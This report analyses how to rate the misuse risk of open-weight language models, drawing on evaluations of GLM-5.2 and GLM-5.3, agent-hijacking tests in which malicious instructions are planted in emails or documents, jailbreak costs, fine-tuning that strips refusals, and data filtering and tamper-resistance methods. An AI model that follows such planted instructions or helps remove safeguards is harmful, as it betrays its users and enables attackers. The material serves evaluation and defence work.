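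A model that complies with requests to write exploits may still be bad at writing them. In CAISI's separate capability test, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the ExploitBench milestones, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. CAISI's later comparison with Kimi K3 put GLM-5.2 at 24.4%. GLM-5.2's score was limited by its skill rather than by refusals.

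This matters more to a risk rating than the model's good behaviour on the 30 malicious requests, because a serious attacker has no reason to announce a malicious purpose. If they present the work as ordinary exploit development, GLM-5.2 will apparently help without a jailbreak or any change to the weights. It might still refuse later steps that these tasks didn't cover, such as using the finished exploit against a company's live network.

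GLM-5.2 did worse on biology. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Public jailbreaks again tended not to help. The results show that the unmodified model has weaker safeguards in biology than the American models. They don't show that it could help someone make a pathogen, because CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

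### The configuration and the lower bound

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers without adding system-level safeguards, because that is what people get if they host the model themselves. It tested the American models as the public uses them, through their developers' services and with any classifiers switched on.

The comparison is fair for someone choosing between the products, but it doesn't show which developer trained refusals into its weights more effectively, because a classifier may have blocked requests that an American model would otherwise have answered. CAISI also warns that GLM-5.2 might behave differently through Z.ai's own service, especially in the tests of safeguards and security.

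CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It says its results are therefore a lower bound, because they measure how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting alone. CAISI measured J, but the risk from an attacker with the weights depends on max(J, W), which could be much higher.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the model's successor, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. In its released form, GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A deceptive prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights, worked 64% of the time. After Anthropic removed the refusals, the model refused only 6% of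 requests, and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, refused 14%.

Someone who saw only the released models' refusal rates could have concluded that GLM-5.3 and Claude were about equally hard to misuse. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly about the dangers of open weights, so it has an interest in this result. Fasano and colleagues also report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, which compares a protected service with a bare model. But the steep fall in refusals after modification agrees with what Tech Against Terrorism and FAR.AI found in other models and doesn't depend on how well Claude did.

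### Why SaferAI found no refusals

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, with an apparently contradictory result. The model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

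The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed in how openly malicious they were. CAISI's 30 cyber requests stated a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks, which stated no such purpose, just as it refused nothing in SaferAI's test. CAISI used the same set-up for both sets of tasks. GLM-5.2 seems to react mainly to signs of bad intent and much less to the danger of the work itself.

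The biology results are harder to reconcile because CAISI keeps its biology questions private, so outsiders can't compare their wording with SaferAI's. But both organisations found GLM-5.2 considerably more willing to help with such questions than the American models they tested.

A single refusal rate can be misleading even when a model's refusal training is intact. In an invented example, a model refuses 90% of openly malicious requests and none of the dual-use ones. If 80 of an evaluator's 100 requests are openly malicious and the rest are dual-use, the model refuses 72. If only 20 are openly malicious, it refuses 18. The model is the same in both cases, so a rater would need a separate refusal rate for each kind of request.

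More refusals on dual-use tasks wouldn't always be better. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2 during an attack on its servers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

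Papadatos also told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models, but it used all the ability it had.

### How evaluators measure agent hijacking

A hijacking test needs a target agent as well as an attacker. AgentDojo, a public testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack, and a bank. Each setting gives the agent tools, such as ones for reading or sending messages. The evaluator assigns the agent a legitimate task and plants malicious instructions in data it will come across. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

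The attack success rate is the share of hijacking scenarios in which the attacker gets what they want. The evaluator counts a hijack as successful whether or not the agent also does its legitimate job well.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much this rate depends on the effort behind the attack. CAISI used AgentDojo to test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the most resistant models at the time. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time in the workspace setting. CAISI and AISI then designed new attacks for this model, developing them on some user tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

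These new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, although the testers had developed them only for the workspace, so a real attacker might not need to know much about how a company has set up its agent. The experiment is old, and newer models are much harder to hijack, but it is still a good reason to doubt a low score based only on well-known attacks.

Evaluators also need to decide how many attempts to allow. A model can respond differently to the same input each time, so an attacker who can send many emails has many chances. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

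1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works only 2% of the time would then have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent in this way. When CAISI repeated attacks involving five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula would have predicted almost 100%. The rate was probably lower because some attacks nearly always worked and others almost never did, so repetition helped only with those in between. An evaluator can't tell from the single-attempt average whether success rates vary this much between attacks.

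An average also mixes minor harms with serious ones. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each task. It found that attacks making the agent run a malicious script were highly successful and also highly dangerous, since the script could allow further attacks on the user's computer.

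Competitions can reveal weaknesses that a fixed test misses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, though attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant, so a company can't assume that the newest open model will be the safest one to give access to its email.

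Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. Hijackers therefore don't have to study the model they want to attack.

Open weights also let someone planning to attack a company's agent download the same model and practise on it in private, where no host will notice the failed attempts. If the developer releases a more resistant version, each company has to install it itself. The measured resistance still has value, but both problems are reasons to test open models with attacks designed for them.

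### GLM-5.2 under hijacking attacks

CAISI's July 2026 report includes agent-hijacking tests. Its private benchmark, HijackEval, puts an agent in a simulated workspace with artificial emails, calendar entries and documents. In the main test, CAISI used 31 publicly available attacks to pursue four malicious tasks through an email, a calendar event or a document. For each model and each combination of task and route, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success on another.

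None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Choosing the best attack for each model makes this a harder test than using one standard attack on all of them. A big improvement on the DeepSeek result is plausible, even if the two evaluations aren't directly comparable. However, all 31 attacks were public, and the rise from 11% to 81% in CAISI's earlier work also started from public attacks.

CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model by trying one after another. It ran the search five times per model, using only one malicious task and one route. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, and that level of confidence seems about right for such a narrow test.

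Some of the remaining gap may come from protections outside the weights, since CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards on and GLM-5.2 without any. A company that uses GLM-5.2 could add protections, such as requiring a person to approve payments or blocking the agent from running downloaded programs. A careful company might therefore be safer than CAISI's result suggests, but an attacker who wants to misuse the model gains only by removing protections.

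GLM-5.2's result isn't typical of open models. In a newer comparison by Gray Swan, Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon followed hidden instructions within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, while Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so 94.3% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these figures and says that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, pointed out that companies that host an open model themselves want it to behave reasonably well by default. This score is most useful to those companies.

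CAISI accurately describes GLM-5.2's overall performance on safeguards and security as "mixed", but the good results don't offset the bad ones because they concern different risks. Resistance to hijacking protects a company from strangers who send it email, but it doesn't stop the company's own staff, or anyone else with the weights, from using the model to write exploits. If a model reaches the High cyber level, a hijacking score of zero is no reason to rate its misuse risk lower.

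### Whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens the protection

The argument so far depends on honest users running the model as published, but many of them will train it further. A bank might fine-tune an open model on its own customer-service records and unintentionally make it easier to hijack, in which case the published score would no longer apply to the model the bank uses.

This objection is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but they did not measure hijacking. Resistance to hijacking is also a trained behaviour, and some of it may come from refusal training. An agent that declines to install malware for its user may also decline when the request comes from a hidden instruction. Further training that weakens refusals therefore probably affects resistance to hijacking in some cases.

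The problem could affect many people. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI noted in its DeepSeek evaluation that fine-tuned versions of Chinese models were appearing increasingly often in open communities. Someone who picks one of these versions may not know what its maker trained it on or whether anyone has tested it for hijacking since it was fine-tuned.

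Security researchers who use a model without refusals for legitimate work have particular reason to be cautious when it acts as an agent that reads suspicious files. Those files may well contain hostile instructions, and removing the refusals may also have weakened the model's ability to resist them.

CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores its weights with less numerical precision, because Z.ai seems to serve that version. It checked that compression hadn't significantly reduced the model's ability by reproducing Z.ai's scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Those checks don't cover hijacking, so a business that compresses the model much further to run it on cheaper hardware can't assume that CAISI's hijacking result still holds.

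Despite this objection, hijacking scores are still more informative than jailbreak scores. A bank that accidentally weakens its agent would want to know and fix it. It can repeat the test on its own version, using the improvements to AgentDojo that CAISI has published, and it can restrict what the agent is able to do. Someone who removes refusals to get help with an attack has no reason to do any of this.

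Many businesses will fine-tune a model before using it, so a developer could make the published hijacking score more useful by fine-tuning the model on several ordinary tasks before release, testing each version, and reporting the range of scores. If resistance fell from nearly 100% to 60% after a little training on customer-service records, deployers would know to run their own tests. If it hardly changed, the original score would be a reasonable guide for most businesses.

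### What a rater can still learn from a jailbreak score

For people who use an open model through a hosting company, a jailbreak score means much the same as it does for a closed model. The host can also add a classifier such as Mistral's recently released Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language. The rater should ideally test the hosted service itself, since two companies could offer the same weights with very different protections. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are closest to what a host would get if it added no protections.

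Resistance to jailbreaks can make a hosted model much more expensive to attack. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) compares four closed models, each tested with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

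A rise from $58 to $14,200 makes a hosted model about 245 times as expensive to break by this method. The same improvement would matter much less if the weights were public. Suppose removing the model's refusals costs $200, roughly what researchers paid in the 2023 experiment that Hadley cites. An attacker with the weights would choose the cheaper route, so the improvement would raise their cost only from $58 to $200. If they could download a modified copy, the improvement might not raise their cost at all. Very large models could cost more to modify, but an attacker would still not have to pay more than the cost of removing the refusals.

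Jailbreak scores also help in assessing casual misuse. Someone with little skill might copy a public jailbreak from a website, so the best of 30 is a sensible test for this group. If they pasted one into GLM-5.2 with an openly malicious hacking request, they would probably get little help, whereas R1-0528 would probably have answered. That difference could prevent some harm, as long as these users don't look for a modified copy instead. GLM-5.2 should get only limited credit even for resisting casual misuse, because its results were weaker in biology and it develops exploits when nobody mentions a bad purpose.

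A rater might also treat the score as evidence of how careful the developer is. FAR.AI argues that the weaknesses it found were preventable, because attackers had already documented the techniques and other developers had defended against them. A poor score on such a test suggests that a company either didn't check for known weaknesses or didn't act on what it found, which is a good reason to examine its other safety claims more closely, including those about open models.

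This evidence is hard to interpret, as Z.ai's record shows. The company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, and CAISI notes that it reported no results of its own for safeguards, agent security or cyber capabilities. Yet GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks and hijacking attacks fairly well. Z.ai was visibly more cautious with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Anthropic then got past the model's safeguards in most of its tests.

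A good jailbreak score is also a poor guide to the safety measures that matter most once the weights are public. A developer that made refusals robust but never checked its pretraining data for hazardous material would get a better jailbreak score than one that filtered the data thoroughly and did only basic refusal training. Yet the second developer's model might well be harder to misuse.

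## Which protections in the weights could still count

Refusals do little to lower an open-weight model's risk rating because people can easily remove them. Researchers have therefore looked for more durable protections. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, or train the finished model to resist later changes. Filtering has so far been harder to undo, though mainly for biology.

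### The test a protection has to pass

A rater should credit a protection in the weights only if it still holds after a competent, well-funded team has tried to train it away. The developer also has to report how large that attempt was, because calling a model "tamper-resistant" means little without a figure for how much tampering it resists. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them onerous.

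Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare testing a model's safeguards with certifying safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The buyer learns how much protection to expect without assuming that burglars can't open the safe. A developer could make a similar claim about a model, for example that it still failed a test of weapons-related biology after three skilled engineers had spent two months and $100,000 trying to restore the knowledge.

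Researchers often report the number of training steps used in an attack. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and its weights are then adjusted. Steps are easy to count but are a poor measure of effort. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deep Ignorance* that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost. A more useful report would give the cost of computing power and training data, the team's expertise, and the number of approaches it tried, since an attacker needs only one that works.

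Qi and colleagues also distinguish protection against deliberate attackers from protection against users who weaken a safeguard by accident. A protection that survives ordinary fine-tuning but not an attack would help a company that adapts a model for customer service. It deserves credit for that, but it should not count in a rating of severe misuse risk.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learned dangerous biology would be hard to teach that material later. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models learned from unfiltered text and others from text without material related to biological threats.

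The strictest version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of specialist terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on expert knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but fairly harmless in itself. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, after finding that always picking the longest answer would score 46%. On a harder version of the exam, where models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

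The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid the protections added after pretraining, but didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while the protections added after pretraining had only suppressed it.

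Ten thousand steps is still a small attack. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of that length would cost about $50, and that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly enough to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount the models withstood. This disagreement hardly affects a rating, because a run twice as long would still cost about $100.

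Getting the data could cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection that, together with its exams, had cost over $200,000 to create. They think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial help from experts, and that truly hazardous material could be even harder to assemble. This would be a serious obstacle for a small group that wants a model's help because it has no expert, but a much smaller one for a government laboratory. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much protection the difficulty of finding data gives.

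Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and included the paper's abstract with each one, and the filtered models did well. A model that knows nothing about a virus can still explain a paper about it, so an attacker with the right documents or a search tool could supply some of the missing knowledge.

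O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the documents without the model, which would limit how much the model adds. But a novice may need help choosing the right paper and understanding it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and suspect the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with full internet access. They knew of no test of this in large models.

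The researchers also combined filtering with circuit breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. The combination stopped models from using the supplied abstracts, but no set of protections withstood all the attacks in the study.

### Whether filtering works in larger models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size, and the researchers hadn't trained them to hold conversations. OpenAI had less success when it filtered the data for gpt-oss, a far more capable model. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but that its success may depend on how a developer does it. They find developers' results hard to compare because model cards often don't include how much data the developer removed.

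Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, directly studied how model size changes the effect of data filtering. They used protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Removing viral proteins from the data reduced performance on those proteins more in the larger models and left performance on other proteins mostly unchanged. The researchers cite two other 2026 studies that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

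Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. At the same prices, fine-tuning a 650-million-parameter model would have cost about $15. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. That would deter some individuals, but not an attacker with millions of dollars to spend, like the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss. The estimate is very rough because nobody has tested filtering on a model anywhere near that large. It also leaves out the cost of data, which was negligible for these models because most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

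### Why a capability test already credits filtering

Filtering reduces the dangerous knowledge a model can provide, whether or not the model refuses. In the formula for residual risk, filtering lowers C, the chance that a compliant model gives an attacker decisive help. It does not change s, the chance that the refusals hold.

Suppose C would have been 0.6 without filtering and is 0.2 with it. An evaluator who tests the filtered model and estimates C at 0.2 has already counted the benefit. If the developer's safeguards report then cut the risk by another two thirds because of the filtering, the figure would fall to about 0.07 and the same protection would count twice. (These numbers are invented.)

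The capability test has to include capabilities an attacker could restore. Evaluators should fine-tune the filtered model on the kind of material the developer removed, and test it with access to a search tool and relevant documents. If this raises C from 0.2 to 0.5, the rating should use 0.5. OpenAI did part of this with gpt-oss.

The same reasoning applies to any other protection in the weights. If it survives malicious fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model will score lower on dangerous tasks, so the rater doesn't need to credit the protection separately. A durability report is still useful because it shows who could raise the score from 0.2 to 0.5. Almost anyone could achieve an increase that costs $100, but very few could achieve one that costs $5 million and needs a team of virologists.

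### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer that has already trained its model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, a method for adding protection after training. TAR starts with a model whose dangerous knowledge has been suppressed. It then repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning fail, while also training the model to keep its other abilities.

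"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The paper assumed that no attacker would spend a large share of the cost of pretraining, since such an attacker could train an unprotected model instead. The table gives scores on the biology, chemistry and cyber parts of the WMDP exam, where random guessing would score 25%.

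| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, unprotected model | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

On average, the attacks recovered little of the suppressed knowledge. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose competitors don't use it. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model with TAR, compared with 72.5% against one with ordinary refusal training.

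#### How the result depends on the test

An average over many attacks can make a protection look stronger than it is, because an attacker will use only the most effective one. Qi and colleagues examined a version of TAR that was said to resist 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps, and found that 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on a single approach.

Qi and colleagues then repeated three of the original attacks on biology knowledge five times each, using the TAR researchers' code. The original study had reported that two of these attacks failed and one partly worked. In its best run, each attack raised the model's score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. The original results fell within the range of these runs, so they were probably accurate reports of single runs, but the attacks hadn't been repeated often enough to show how much the outcome varied.

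Exam scores could also be misleading. An early TAR model scored about 25% when Qi and colleagues used the standard format, but over 45% when they presented the same questions differently and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became too sensitive to harmless biology questions. Further training on harmless material also restored much of its dangerous knowledge, which suggests TAR had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed a similar check, although it used different harmless text.

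RepNoise, another method that Qi and colleagues tested, had similar problems. They think some such protections may still make attacks harder, but they want developers to say exactly which attacks a protection can withstand.

#### What later studies found

Researchers who propose a protection often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams test these protections, the best last only several hundred steps, and methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general abilities. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench partly because studies used such different attacks and measures that it was hard to tell which protections were promising.

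Attacks that involve no fine-tuning are also a threat. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue that these protections are meant to stop an attacker from adding harmful knowledge to a model, although pretrained models already contain a good deal of it. They tried simple, well-known attacks of this kind, which raised the success rate against protected models on three sets of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run their own copy of a model may not need to change its weights.

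A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model withstood a million-dollar fine-tuning attack, even if the model were still cheap to misuse by other means. The durability test should include every practical kind of attack, and the rating should depend on the cheapest one that works.

Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer approach that is closer to filtering than to TAR. During pretraining, the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, then removes that part before release. The developer could publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted users. Legitimate researchers could then still access the knowledge, which filtering would deny them, but the published model would have to pass the same durability test.

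### Why filtering suits biology better than cyber

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small share of its training documents, but works poorly for general tendencies, such as being willing to help with harmful requests. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic or harmful text, and found that these weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. A model can agree to explain how a virus spreads between mammals with almost none of the specialist knowledge that the explanation requires. So a developer can't use filtering to make refusals durable.

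Much of the knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon fits this description. It is concentrated in specialist papers and textbooks, and a model can write contracts or computer programs well without it. Filtering it out hurts biologists most, including those who work on vaccines, and may also weaken the model on subjects that aren't dangerous, because a broad filter removes many harmless documents too.

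Cyber skill is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. Finding security flaws and fixing ordinary bugs both require a model to read code closely, predict what a program will do with unexpected input, and test its guesses. The developer could remove malware and published attack code from the training data, but a good programming model might work out many attacks without them. Removing enough programming material to prevent this would leave a model few customers want, and defenders would lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

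Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as offensive hacking and defensive security. They also ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter, which seems especially likely for cyber. Consistent with these doubts, Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored well on Moonshot's own hacking test after the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training.

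TAR's cyber and general-knowledge scores both come from multiple-choice exams, which don't measure whether the model could still write a program or break into one. Its cyber result therefore isn't a clear counterexample, even though the model's cyber score fell almost to chance and its general knowledge suffered less than in the other two subjects.

Missing data is probably a smaller obstacle for a cyber attacker than for a biological one. Hacking competitions publish many of their exercises, and a computer can check whether a solution works, whereas checking a laboratory procedure may require an expert and weeks of work. Filtering could therefore keep a model below the High threshold in biology but do little to lower its cyber rating.

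### What is still missing

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open language models released in 2025. The developers of six reported selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. No developer reported training a model to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss had documented tampering tests. Developers may have done more than they reported, but a rater can't give credit for undocumented work.

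The research also has gaps. Casper and colleagues say that evaluators have no standard procedure for tampering tests and don't know which attacks they need to run. Researchers have mostly tested protections against fine-tuning, and much less against other ways of altering a model. They don't know whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need stricter filters. Nobody has a tamper-resistant way to stop a model from using dangerous documents it is given. Developers also may not be able to make tampering expensive enough to matter, since an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

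Companies also have little incentive to solve these problems. The research may fail, and even a successful protection will resist only a certain amount of tampering. Without a common test, a developer would have no accepted way to show that the durable protection it paid for was better than a competitor's superficial one.

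## Whether capability alone should set the risk level

If refusals count for little once the weights are public, a rater could score an open-weight model on its dangerous abilities alone. Some critics reply that people may already be able to get the same abilities elsewhere. Others want the rating to account for the many users who will never modify the model, or for the few protections that might survive modification. These views lead to four rating rules, which can produce quite different results for the same model.

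### Capability without refusals

The capability rule rates an open model by what it can do when it doesn't refuse. The best argument for the rule is that a determined person can obtain a version that doesn't refuse, and evaluators can test that version without forecasting who will misuse it. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI accepted the first point, warning that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

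Few organisations set the risk level by capability alone. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI assesses capability on its own, but then considers safeguards and rival models before deciding on a release. Tse and colleagues come closer to using capability alone, since they want evaluators to test an open model after adversarial fine-tuning.

That extra training can make a model much more capable. Z.ai built GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the *GLM-5.3* model card attributes every gain to later training. On ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit-development test, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another team with enough money and skill could in principle have made a similar improvement. A rater who only removed GLM-5.2's refusals would have missed that potential. Not many attackers could have matched Z.ai,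 though. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company needed more practice environments than its developers could build, so it used AI agents to build them.

The main objection to the capability rule is that it gives the same rating to the first open model that can write a browser exploit and to the tenth, although the tenth may add almost nothing to the danger. The rule also depends on tests that can overstate ability. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can presumably spot what a tester has changed, but that wouldn't help an attacker find a flaw that was already in the original.

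### Risk beyond what is already available

The marginal rule rates a release by the risk it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known version in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. The argument for the rule is that withholding a model does nothing to stop a group that can already get the same help elsewhere.

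Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An evaluator identifies a specific threat, then works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The evaluator next looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When they applied the method to earlier studies of misuse, Kapoor and colleagues found that most hadn't done enough to establish an added risk. They judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, but that from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. The cyber judgement is from 2024, and applying the method to a model like GLM-5.3 would require a new one.

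The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

An estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. A closed model should count only for the help attackers could get from it despite its safeguards. As an invented example, suppose a hosted model could solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks, but its classifiers let an attacker complete only 20%. A new open model that solves 50% is less capable than the hosted model but would help that attacker much more. The tests in which UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards were therefore the right way to compare capability, but they are the wrong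 baseline for marginal risk.

Closed models also contribute to the baseline. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". But Anthropic could ban and report the accounts and use what it learned to improve its safeguards. An attacker using a hosted model risks being caught or cut off, and a private copy removes that risk even if it is no more capable than the hosted model.

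The capabilities in the baseline also have to be real. In June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 said that its system for finding vulnerabilities had matched Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected defenders. Baptista and Chen of Reuters noted that nobody had independently verified this. A developer that included such an unverified claim in its baseline could make its own release look harmless.

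#### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a limited version of the marginal rule. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

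The last condition would be hard to meet with an open release. If OpenAI and a rival both published weights whose refusals anyone could remove, OpenAI's safeguards would hardly be more protective against the people most likely to misuse the model. OpenAI would need a protection that survived tampering, or some limit on who got the weights. The condition is easier to meet for a hosted model, because almost any working classifier makes it better protected than a model without one. But a condition this easy to meet lets the least careful developer determine how far the others may relax their safeguards.

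### How small additions accumulate

The marginal rule can approve a series of releases that together add a large risk. In a made-up example, society can tolerate public models that score up to 60 for dangerous capability. The best model available to attackers scores 40, and the rule allows each release to add up to 5 points. If five developers publish models in turn, each 4 points better than the last, the rule approves every release, and the best score available to attackers rises to 60.

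| Release | Best score available before | New model's score | Points added by this release | Points added in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 44 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 48 | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 52 | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 56 | 60 | 4 | 20 |

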